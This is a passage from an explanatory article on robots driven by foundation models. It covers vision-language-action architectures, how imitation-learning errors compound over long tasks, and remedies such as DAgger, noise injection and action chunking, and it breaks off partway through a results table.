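# Robots run by foundation models: how errors grow, what pretraining leaves out, and how failures pass between connected systems

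## What is a foundation-model robot, and what is it connected to?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text and pictures from the web, and then adapted to many narrower tasks. The models behind chatbots are foundation models. A foundation-model robot gets its plans, its movements or both from such a network. It may be an arm on a table, a wheeled base or a humanoid. For a long time, engineers either programmed robots for one motion sequence at a time or trained a separate small network for each robot and task. Developers of the newer machines hope that knowledge from the web will carry over to physical work.

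The neural network rarely runs the robot alone. Often another model splits the job into steps, and a faster program keeps the robot balanced. Cameras, motors, communication links and sometimes a remote operator also affect what the robot does, and a fault can start in any of them.

### How a robot gets its policy

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. In these machines the rule is a trained network. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it in the usual notation:

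π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …], with H entries

Iₜ stands for the camera images at moment t, ℓₜ for the instruction in words, and qₜ for the robot's readings of its own body, such as the angle of each joint. The bar means "given". The output Aₜ is an action chunk, a short run of H actions that the network predicts together. The robot carries out some or all of them before the network predicts another chunk from new images.

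Most policies are first trained to imitate people. A demonstration is a recording of a person controlling the robot to do a task. For example, in *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an operator wear a virtual-reality headset and a motion tracker on each ankle, and hold a controller in each hand, while a Unitree G1 humanoid followed the operator's movements. They recorded the robot's camera images, its body readings and the actions it executed, collecting two hours of data for each task. The next step, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded action.

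This is ordinary supervised learning, and it has a known weakness called compounding error. The recordings cover situations that a skilled human got the robot into, but the finished policy has to deal with situations that its own actions produce. A small mistake can therefore lead to an unfamiliar scene and then to a larger mistake.

The network has already been pretrained when it learns from the two hours of data, which would be very little on their own. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, and fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular robot or task. Pretraining data has grown fast. According to Kadam and Parsa, Google's RT-1 learned in 2022 from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots of one type. By late 2024 the startup Physical Intelligence was using about 10,000 hours of robot data, and a recent release in Nvidia's GR00T line added 20,000 hours of video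 that people filmed from their own point of view.

### From choosing skills to producing movement

The earliest of these systems used older methods to control movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), a blog post on how these designs developed, describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which the language model PaLM served as the planner. A planner is the higher-level model that splits a task into steps and issues commands. SayCan could use only the skills on a fixed list that its engineers had prepared. PaLM scored how useful each skill would be as the next step, and the system weighted that score by an estimate of whether the skill would work from where the robot stood.

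To remove the list, developers had to get the large model itself to produce movements. They started with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a shelf, a VLM can describe where the green bin is, but its text output can't drive a motor. Developers therefore add robot data to the training and give the model an output for actions. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements.

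Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, controls a robot by outputting movements as text tokens. Its developers divided each dimension of movement (hand forward, hand left, wrist rotation and so on) into 256 steps and assigned each step a token, so the model could output a movement the same way it output a word, with no new output layer. They fine-tuned it on robot recordings and web data together. The drawbacks were coarse movement and slow computation. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran one to three times a second.

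Physical Intelligence's π0 (October 2024) replaced the tokens with continuous commands. It joins a much smaller VLM to an "action expert", a set of extra weights that refines random numbers over several passes into a smooth chunk of commands, a technique called flow matching. Generating one chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the robot can carry out up to 50 commands a second. Kadam and Parsa call this kind of output the current default in frontier systems.

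A VLA turns an instruction into motion, but most VLAs receive only current images and keep no record of what they did a minute ago. Long jobs require keeping track of progress, so recent systems again include a planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) already paired a reasoning model with a VLA. On July 30, Parada (2026) announced the Gemini Robotics 2 family in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. This family extends the pairing to whole humanoids. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning), Gemini Robotics 2 is the VLA, and a smaller VLA, On-Device 2, runs on the robot's own hardware.

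This division of labour may not last. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, commanded a simulated robot's hand directly, with no VLA and no task-specific fine-tuning. It averaged 22.48% success over 42 tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best trained robot policy in the comparison. Both success rates are low, and the general model is slow and expensive to run.

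### One command, from sentence to motor

In Google DeepMind's launch demonstration, someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf", in the wording of ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026). The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and places it. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google had trained the model specifically for every task in the launch video. Parada does not say whether ER 2 or a separate balance program took part in this task, so the full chain given here is an illustration pieced together from documents on several robots.

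The planner receives text, images, video and audio, and it returns text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Its output contains no joint angles, but some of it consists of tool calls, which are requests to run a named function. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare the VLA as one of these tools, alongside others such as navigation. For the watering can, the planner might issue "pick up the watering can", follow the video until that step looks complete, and then issue "place it in the green bin on the bottom shelf".

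The VLA receives that short instruction along with the current camera images and the robot's joint readings, and returns numbers in chunks. On the G1 humanoid that Chen and colleagues used, with an earlier On-Device model as the VLA, the numbers are target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a walking velocity and a heading for the body. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds, and the VLA computes the next one only after the robot has finished the last. If the can rolls 0.2 seconds into a chunk, the arm keeps reaching for the old spot for another 1.4 seconds.

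Those targets go to a controller, the lower-level policy or program that turns commands into movement. The balance controller on a humanoid receives the VLA's targets and the state of the body, and returns a command for every joint, including the leg joints for which the VLA on the G1 gave no targets. It has to run much faster than the VLA. Figure, a humanoid maker, says of its own system in *Introducing Helix 02* that the network that processes camera images produces joint targets 200 times a second, and the balance network beneath it issues motor commands 1,000 times a second.

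At the lowest level, each motor receives a command and turns its joint, and sensors measure the position the joint actually reached. This often differs from the commanded position, for example because a full watering can is heavy, or because crouching to a bottom shelf moves the robot's weight, cameras and hand at once. Chen and colleagues point out that the same action chunk can have different physical results depending on how closely the joints track their targets, how much they give under load, how long the signals take, and what the hand touches on the way.

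Builders put the boundaries between layers in different places. Figure's camera-reading network sets targets for every joint, including the legs, while the VLA on the G1 sends only a velocity and a heading for the lower body. The messages also differ in form. A planner like ER 2 passes its steps down in words, which an engineer can later read in a log. Figure's top layer passes down a list of numbers that only the next network can use, so if the top layer mistakes the blue bin for the green one, a person cannot see the mistake in the message.

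### The connections around the VLA

An interface is a point where one part of the system passes commands, observations or reports to another. Some interfaces are above the VLA, where instructions come from, some are below it, where movement and measurement happen, and others are to the side. The last column gives examples of the many faults each interface can have.

| Position | Connected to | What passes across | One thing that can go wrong |
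|---|---|---|---|
| Above | User | Instructions, corrections | Two green bins stand on the shelf and the instruction fits both |
| Above | Planner | Steps in words; progress in return | The planner issues the walking step before the hand has a grip on the can |
| Below | Controllers | Joint targets, walking velocity, heading | The controller cannot reach the target without tipping, so the hand stops short |
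| Below | Motors | Joint commands; measured positions in return | An overheated motor delivers less force than the command requires |
| Below | Sensors | Images, joint readings, touch | The robot's forearm hides the can from the head camera |
| Beside | Tools | Function calls and their results | A map tool returns the position of a shelf that someone has since moved |
| Beside | Other robots | Requests, status, objects | One robot lets go before the other has hold |
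| Beside | Networks | Traffic to and from a model on a remote computer | The connection drops halfway through a reach |
| Beside | Remote operators | Video out, steering commands in | The operator steers by a picture that is already a second old |

The connections at the side may look more optional than they are. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose developers named their hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud. Among these models, small embedded computers were used only for the on-robot half of a split system. On-Device 2 is meant to work without a network, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) still recommends adding a reasoning model above the VLA and separate controllers below it for balance, force and collision avoidance.

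### Wrong actions, wrong reports, late actions

The faults in the table all reach the world or the next component as a wrong action, a late action or a wrong report. A wrong action is a movement that does not serve the task, such as closing the hand on air beside the handle or putting the can in the blue bin. A late action suited the scene when the model computed it but no longer does when the motors carry it out. If someone slides the bin aside in between, for example, the hand releases the can over bare shelf. A wrong report is a false account of an action that one part passes to another. The success detector, which is the model or rule that judges whether a step is complete, might return "done" when the can is on the floor.

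Wrong reports are the least familiar of these, and Google's developer tutorial *Task orchestration* contains a clear example. Its sample program asks an ER model to pick up a blue block and place it in an orange bowl. The robot is a mock, and its two functions, for moving the arm and working the gripper, only print a line of text. The program sends the planner a photograph at the start and no further images. After each call, it returns "success" without checking anything. In the sample output, the planner makes nine sensible calls and then reports that it has completed the task, though no block has moved.

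Google labels the robot a mock and provides the code to teach the calling pattern, so this doesn't count as an incident. But if a developer connected a real arm and kept that line, the planner would receive "success" even when the gripper closed on nothing. A better grasping policy would make failed grasps rarer, but the planner would still be told that they had succeeded.

ER 2 accepts live video, which lets the planner check progress for itself. Hansen and Xu measured how well the model tracks progress by having it sort video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models they tested. Blind guessing would score 20% if the frames were spread evenly across the bands, so the model does get information from the video. But the score counts placing a frame one band too high as the same error as marking an untouched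 job nearly finished, so it doesn't show how often a planner would move on with the can still on the floor.

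## Why do small errors grow as a robot acts?

Errors can compound on a robot because each action affects the next image the policy receives. In training, that image comes from a recording, so an output that is a centimetre off doesn't change it. On the robot, the same error leaves the hand a centimetre too far left in the next image.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. A photo classifier that mislabels a dog has no effect on which photo comes next. A robot's policy does affect its next input, so the assumption fails, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Low error on recorded demonstrations therefore doesn't guarantee low error on the robot. How much worse the robot can do depends on the kind of action it takes and on how a small mistake affects its physical situation.

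### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes H steps, a number called the horizon, and that at each step a policy has probability ε of picking a different action from the expert, the field's word for whoever gave the demonstrations. Suppose also that after its first mistake the robot achieves nothing for the rest of the task.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out the expected loss in a few lines. For the first mistake to come at step t, the policy has to get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. The robot then loses step t and everything after it, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Multiply the two and add up over every possible t:

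expected lost steps = Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹

When Hε is well below 1, the factors of (1 − ε) have little effect, and dropping them leaves ε times the sum H + (H − 1) + … + 1, or about εH²/2.

Take a policy that gets 9,999 steps in 10,000 right, so that ε = 0.0001. The full sum gives these figures:

| | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistake | 4.9% | 9.5% |
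| Average steps lost when there is a mistake | 253 | 509 |
| Expected lost steps | 12.3 | 48.4 |

Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the chance of an error. It also doubles how much of the task an error can affect, so the expected loss rises about fourfold. π0 can issue 50 commands a second, so 1,000 steps take only 20 seconds if each command counts as a separate decision.

The theorem itself is a little more pessimistic than this sum. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

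J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a policy, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and π* is the expert's policy. The factor of a half has gone because ε is now an average over all the steps, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. A policy could make every one of its mistakes at the first step. It would then slip there with probability Hε and lose all H steps each time. Ross and Bagnell gave an example with a loss of exactly this size, so nobody can tighten the bound without assuming something more.

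A robot may recover from an error, although the earlier sum assumes it never does. If an arm nudges a watering can, the can is usually still in front of it. Ross and colleagues account for recovery with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uHε, which grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. If the expert could repair any error within five steps, the 1,000-step policy would lose at most half a step on average, compared with 48 steps in the earlier sum.

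There is a catch. In this version, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and recordings of an expert do not measure that. (DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduce, has the expert label those situations as well.)

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. With |S| possible states and N demonstrations, every algorithm has some task on which it loses on the order of |S|H²/N, even if it can query the expert as it learns. Plain cloning of a consistent expert already achieves that rate. They also noticed that cloning learns Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly from a single demonstration. The quadratic bound takes ε as given, but much depends on how large ε is after training on real data.

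### Logarithmic loss and long tasks

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved that the penalty for long horizons can disappear. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give the result in compact form. Let n be the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies that training chooses among, and let the robot earn at most 1 per step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

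H · log|Π| / n

and if the expert varies, it is H · √(log|Π| / n). An H remains in both, but H is also the most that the robot could earn. As a share of the task, the guaranteed shortfall is the same at 1,000 steps as at 500.

The result depends on training the policy with logarithmic loss. This penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action in the demonstration. Summed over one demonstration, these penalties equal minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Minimising the total therefore selects the policy under which complete recorded episodes are most likely, and the statistical guarantee applies to whole episodes, whereas the earlier argument counted single steps. If an episode differs from the expert's, the robot loses at most H steps, so the error bound contains only one factor of the horizon, H.

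This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because longer demonstrations contain more training examples, so ε can fall as H rises. If doubling the length of the demonstrations in the example above halves ε to 0.00005, the policy loses about 25 steps of the 1,000-step task instead of 48. That is 2.5% of the task, the same share that the 500-step policy lost.

The conditions are fairly demanding. The set of candidate policies has to include the expert's own, and one rule has to apply at every step of the task. If the expert may follow a different rule at each step, training has to pick H rules, so log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the error can again grow with the square of H.

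The set must also be small compared with the data, but for large networks it is too large. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that log|Π| is about 11 billion on a crude count, while RT-1 learned from about 130,000 episodes. Putting a VLA's size into the formula therefore yields no useful failure rate. The result is much more useful for understanding how a longer horizon affects the guarantee than for judging how good any particular robot is.

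Finally, the policy must be able to match the expert's actions exactly, with high probability. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. As long as each token it outputs matches the demonstration, the text so far is identical to the demonstration, and there is no error for the next step to enlarge. Standard next-token pretraining also already minimises the right loss.

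### Why movement is different

A robot arm never repeats a movement exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much this matters with the simple problem of learning a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The curve is never steeper than 1, and the training data give its exact height at n random points. A learning algorithm can get to within about 1/n of the true curve, but in the worst case it never outputs exactly the right height at a new point. If only exact matches count, its error rate is then 100% however large n is.

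Putting ε = 1 into the quadratic bound gives H², which is more than the robot can lose. The log-loss guarantee fails for a related reason. It uses a distance between probability distributions that doesn't depend on how far apart two actions are. By this measure, an expert who always turns the wrist 12.40 degrees differs as much from a policy that turns it 12.41 degrees as from one that turns it 90 degrees.

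The theory therefore has to take account of the size of an error, and then it matters whether the physical system shrinks small errors or enlarges them. Simchowitz and colleagues borrow a definition from control theory. Run the same system twice, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is exponentially stable (their full term is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable) if

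‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, summed over k = 1 to t

for some C of at least 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1. The left side is the gap between the two runs. The first term on the right is what remains of a difference at the start, and the sum is what remains of every difference in the commands since. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the effect of a nudge is down to 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Even a policy that errs by the same amount at every step drifts by at most ten times that amount. A marble in a bowl of syrup is roughly like this, and a pencil balanced on its point is not.

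The paper's main result is that cloning can be unsafe even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The system has to be stable under the *learned* policy. If it is, the error on the robot is at most a fixed multiple of the error in training, whatever the horizon. But a policy can be very close to the expert's on all the training data and still make a stable system unstable.

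### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two invented systems, each with a two-coordinate state and its own expert. Both systems come to rest if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable. In the relevant demonstrations, the first coordinate is always zero, and under that condition the two systems move identically and the experts act identically. The recordings are therefore the same for both systems, so the robot can't learn which system it is in from any number of them.

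The systems differ in the first coordinate. Suppose something pushes the robot off by x in that direction, and the learned policy responds with a command ax. If the policy also copies the experts in the second coordinate, as the data require, each step multiplies the deviation by

1 + μ + a in system 1, and a − 1 + μ/4 in system 2

where μ is a small positive number that sets how far apart the systems are. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. But the two multipliers are always 2 + 3μ/4 apart, and the gap between −1 and 1 is only 2. Whatever value of a training settles on, the deviation grows in at least one of the systems. The first expert uses a = −(1 + μ), which removes a deviation in system 1 in a single step. In system 2, the same response more than doubles it every step.

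Both systems are stable when left alone. System 1 is stable because a deviation in the first coordinate affects the second, which then pushes back against the deviation. The experts' ordinary action in the second coordinate happens to cancel that push, so a policy that copies the demonstrations faithfully also removes what kept the system stable. A policy that always outputs zero leaves the push in place, but it does not copy the demonstrations.

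The first deviation comes from a second region of starting states, where the correct opening move follows a complicated curve. The policy learns this curve almost perfectly, but its small remaining error makes the robot deviate in the first coordinate. The expert never demonstrates how to correct this deviation because it always makes the opening move exactly right.

Write δₙ for the scale of the error that n demonstrations leave in training. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an algorithm can get its training error down to a constant times δₙ, while for every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy there is a system on which the error in execution is at least

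C₂ · min{1.05ᴴ δₙ, 1/(ML²)}

C₂ is a constant, L limits how steeply the policy's output can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. The paper writes this gap as exp(Ω(H)), which means it grows at least as fast as eᶜᴴ for some fixed positive c. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200, though the error in the formula stops growing once it reaches the cap. Until then, if δₙ falls as 1/n, every 14 extra steps of horizon require twice as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound from rising.

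"Simple" here means that the policy is smooth, has no memory, and has the same random spread (or none) in every state. The theorem applies however such a policy is trained, whether by behaviour cloning or by reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the algorithm cannot try actions on the real system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from this result that if a better learning procedure cannot remove the problem, developers have to change how the robot executes its actions or how they collect the data.

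Policies that are not simple can avoid this problem. Suppose there is only one coordinate, and every step multiplies the deviation by the same number, either 3 or −3, but the policy has no information about which. The policy applies the correction for 3 on odd steps and the correction for −3 on even steps. One of the two is right, so the deviation reaches zero within two steps and stays there, though it may first grow to six times its original size. A policy with memory could do better by inferring the sign from the result of one step.

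Many current VLAs are not simple in this sense either. π0 turns random numbers into chunks of movement, and the spread of its outputs can differ from one scene to another, so the 1.05ᴴ theorem does not directly cover it. For a broader class of smooth, random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues proved only a weaker result, in which execution errors still shrink more slowly with extra data than training errors do, but the extra error comes from rare runs.

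### Worse than doing nothing

The paper also includes a simulation of the difficult system, with four coordinates and policies trained on 8,192 demonstrations. Each kind of policy ran from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps. The recorded measure was the largest deviation in the coordinate that the expert keeps at zero.

As training went on, plain cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error in execution rose. In two comparison tests, one with no commands and one with random commands, the system deviated more at first, but the deviations did not build up because the system settles by itself. By the end, both tests had better results than the learned policies. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, beat plain cloning, and it did better still when it carried out several actions per prediction.

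The comparison with doing nothing has limited significance, because the score measures only one coordinate in a system that comes to rest on its own, and a robot that sends no commands can't do a task such as putting a watering can in a bin. The result about training seems more useful. Developers commonly choose among versions of a policy by their error on held-out demonstrations, and in this system they would have chosen a worse one that way.

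### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

When the system is unstable by itself, errors can grow exponentially even without restrictions on the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems, each with an expert that controls it perfectly. They show that any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations will have an error of at least a constant times min{2ᴴδₙ, 1} on at least one system in the family. This holds even if the policy is non-smooth, is random or remembers the whole episode. An error of 0.001 reaches 1 after ten doublings. The construction needs at least 24 dimensions for a ten-step task, and more as the horizon grows. In one dimension, tricks like the alternating correction still work.

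A humanoid standing on two legs is an unstable system, but the VLA rarely handles its balance. On the G1, the balance controller does that, so the VLA commands a robot that already corrects its own posture. A good controller can make an unstable system much more stable for the model that commands it.

Better demonstrations can also limit how fast errors grow. In the two-system example, the demonstrations never included a deviation in the first coordinate. A few that start slightly off in that direction would show whether the expert pushes left or right. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. Suppose that at every step after the first, the states in the demonstrations have a smooth probability density that spreads in all directions. Suppose also that the expert keeps the system stable, that both the expert and the learned policy are smooth, and that the training error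 is already small. Then the error of plain cloning grows at most in proportion to H, even if the system is unstable when left alone.

Spread in all directions is hard to achieve. Random disturbances to the expert's commands can produce it if the commands can steer the system in every direction. But an arm with seven joints, a hand, a can and a cluttered table can be slightly off in many directions. A highly skilled operator who never misses also produces recordings with very little spread, and so with few examples of how to correct a mistake.

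### Does cutting movement into tokens help?

RT-2 cuts each dimension of movement into 256 steps. This makes robot control more like text, because the vocabulary is finite, exact matches are possible, and the logarithmic loss applies again, but the guarantee may not carry over.

Cao and Xie examined what happens when a policy is trained on rounded versions of an expert's actions. Statistically, learning to predict the rounded actions works as well as learning to predict text. But the robot then carries out the rounded actions, which differ slightly from those the expert carried out. With 256 equal steps, the difference in each dimension is at most about 0.2% of the range. More demonstrations make the policy better at predicting the rounded actions, but they don't reduce this difference, which affects the robot's motion at every step.

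They find that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon H, rather than exponentially, if the system is stable in roughly the sense above and the tokenised policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. Smoothness here means that two nearly identical states must lead to nearly identical probabilities over the tokens. An expert with no randomness can violate this condition, because a tiny change in state can move the action across a rounding boundary and switch the token with certainty. Human operators vary, which may help. Tokenisers learned from data can have a small rounding error on the demonstrations and still violate the smoothness condition badly. Evenly spaced bins like RT-2's are less prone to this problem.

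So using tokens makes part of the difficulty a matter of physics rather than statistics. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that without conditions like these, the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

### How much of this happens on a real arm?

The exponential results are all worst cases. To prove one, researchers need only find a single family of systems on which every policy of a given kind fails, and Simchowitz and colleagues designed theirs for that purpose. The proofs don't show how often a kitchen or a warehouse resembles these systems. Nor can anyone calculate the failure rate of an actual VLA from 1.05ᴴ or 2ᴴ. That would require data the proofs don't provide, on the policy's errors in the situations it reaches and on how the arm, the objects and the policy together respond to each error.

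Goyal (2026) measured the second of these in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, using twelve simulated manipulation tasks that ranged from simple lifting to opening kitchen drawers. At many points in each task, Goyal changed where one action would move the hand, by about the size of a trained policy's typical error. The simulator then replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and Goyal fitted the rate at which the gap between the altered and original runs grew or shrank, usually over 24 steps. In a second version, the policy chose new actions after the disturbance. For the four kitchen tasks, that policy was GR00T N1.5, a public VLA from Nvidia.

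At most points, the error growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the rest, errors often grew and rarely showed clear shrinkage. In the human demonstrations for one group of tasks, the median rate was 0.009 per step for moving a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut. Over 24 steps, those rates would enlarge an error by about 24% and 50%, respectively. Letting the policy choose new actions seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage, which weakens the hope that a cloned policy will correct itself.

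The arms were simulated, and Goyal disturbed only the position of the hand. Still, the measurements are evidence against the more reassuring theorems' assumption that the physics will absorb a small error. They also don't support the most alarming reading of the exponential bounds, because most of the growth came soon after the disturbance. Extrapolating from the growth rate over the first few steps can therefore greatly overstate how far off the robot will be later.

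## What keeps errors from growing?

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. Most remedies for compounding error try to supply the missing examples. Action chunks are an exception because they need no new data, and researchers disagree about why they work.

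### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced to close the gap between the expert's situations and the robot's. It is a loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let that policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
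4. Add these situations and answers to the data, keeping everything collected before.
5. Retrain on all of it and return to step 2.

If the first policy tends to stop a centimetre to the left of a watering can's handle, the second round of data will include that position and the command that corrects it.

The loop also measures the error rate ε in the situations that the policy reaches, as the bound with one factor of the horizon H requires. That bound also depends on the recoverability constant, μ (written u earlier), which is the most that one wrong action can increase the total loss if the expert then takes over.

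The reason it replaces a factor of H is fairly simple. Imagine a run in which the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. This costs at most μ, and it costs anything only if the two disagree. It takes H such moves to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the policy alone, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μHε

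If the arm can knock the watering can off the table and out of reach, DAgger can't teach it to recover, so μ is about as large as the number of steps left and the bound returns to H²ε. DAgger also can't push ε below the error of the best policy the network could learn from the collected data, which matters if the expert uses information that the network doesn't receive.

Step 3 is hard for a human expert because few people could look at a picture of an arm they aren't steering and state the right joint angles. Robot developers therefore often use a version called human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it is going wrong, and steers it until the problem is fixed. The developers then add the recording of the takeover to the training data.

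Having a person take over from the robot is more practical, but the labels are worse than the theory assumes. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking over disrupts the run, that even skilled operators correct mistakes unevenly, and that corrections do little to improve subtler things such as speed. The team uses takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes.

Developers can also introduce mistakes themselves by adding random noise to the expert's commands while recording what the expert intended. Each disturbance is then followed by an example of how to correct it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The method did about as well as DAgger with only one round of data collection, but recording the noisy commands as if they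 were correct ruined the policy. The method works best when some runs are recorded without noise, because noise moves the robot away from the path it should normally take.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows that demonstrations need not vary in every direction, which removes one difficulty with spreading them out. A policy's errors reach the robot through its commands, so adding noise to those commands spreads the data most in the directions where such errors grow fastest. However, the experts in these tests were trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues concede that adding noise may be undesirable in very dexterous work. Threading a paper slip into a bag is probably an example.

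### Can a robot do better by looking less often?

Policies that execute a chunk of several actions per image usually perform better than policies that take a new image for every action, often by a wide margin. This is surprising because the robot doesn't use new camera images until the chunk is finished, which one might expect to make errors worse.

Zhang and colleagues explain this through stability. On many arms, the policy outputs a position for the hand and a faster controller moves the hand there. If something knocks the hand off course, the controller still pulls it towards the next commanded position, and the deviation shrinks as long as the commands stay the same. A policy that takes a new image at every step changes its commands in response to the deviation. Its training data may never have included that deviation, so the response can enlarge it. While the policy executes a chunk,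 it doesn't respond, and the deviation has time to die away.

Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the policy's next response can enlarge whatever remains by at most ten times. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the deviation remains, so the robot is closer to its intended path after each chunk and response than it was before. At π0's 50 commands a second, 22 steps take less than half a second. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement, so chunks can be fairly short. Zhang and colleagues prove that once chunks are long enough, the error on the robot is at most a fixed multiple of the error in training, however long the task.

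This works only if the robot executes the chunk. A policy that predicts 22 actions, carries out one and then predicts again gets none of the guaranteed benefit. The proof also assumes that each predicted chunk would be a stable plan under some model of the physics, though that model may be wrong.

The main test used Tool Hang, a precise simulated assembly task. Policies trained on 100 runs from an expert network did much better when they executed slightly longer action chunks. Neither human habits nor hidden objects could explain this result, because the expert received the full state of the simulation and always did the same thing in the same state. On HalfCheetah, which has no controller pulling the body back to a commanded position, executing chunks severely hurt performance.

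The stability assumption is weak. In Goyal's simulations, robot arms seldom clearly reduced a disturbance, even though action chunks are standard practice on such arms. The benefit of chunking may come from something other than stability.

### Chunks as a substitute for memory

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that executing actions in chunks can make up for a policy's lack of memory. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most policies receive only the last frame or two. For example, an operator might always pause for ten frames before closing the gripper. The image hardly changes during the pause, and in the recordings it is followed by "stay" nine times and by "move" once. A policy without memory can at best learn to move with a probability of one in ten at each step, so about one run in eight would still be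 waiting after 20 steps. If training overestimates the chance of staying, the robot may wait until time runs out. A chunk that covers the whole pause avoids this because the policy doesn't have to decide again partway through.

The test used policies that received two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. The four simulated tasks were screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear, and doing several jobs in a kitchen. With human demonstrations, success first rose and then fell as the robot executed more of the predicted actions. With demonstrations from artificial experts that needed no memory beyond the policy's own input, executing one action at a time was best in all four tasks.

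The table-leg task gives the clearest evidence. The researchers took the memoryless expert and added human-like habits, such as waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Longer chunks then worked better again. The gear task is harder to interpret because the artificial expert's data included random noise to stop its insertions from being too perfect, and adding noise is also a method for reducing compounding error.

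They also tried reducing compounding error directly. Starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations of the table-leg task, they ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections in each. A person marked where each failed run went wrong, and the scripted expert took over from there. If chunks mainly guard against compounding error, this should have strongly favored shorter chunks. But the best chunk length did not noticeably change for the expert with human-like habits, and it became only slightly shorter for the memoryless expert.

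The corrections fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, but they didn't stop the robot from hovering over the leg or repeatedly lining it up. This is the limit on ε in practice, because the expert's corrections depended on memory too and so gave the policy more examples that it could not tell apart.

A longer memory removed the need for long chunks. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, a policy that received two frames did best when it executed six actions per image. With 16 or 20 frames, the best number fell to one or two. Zeng and colleagues then tried two tasks on real two-armed robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a barely larger bag. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

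| Task and memory | 2 actions per image | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
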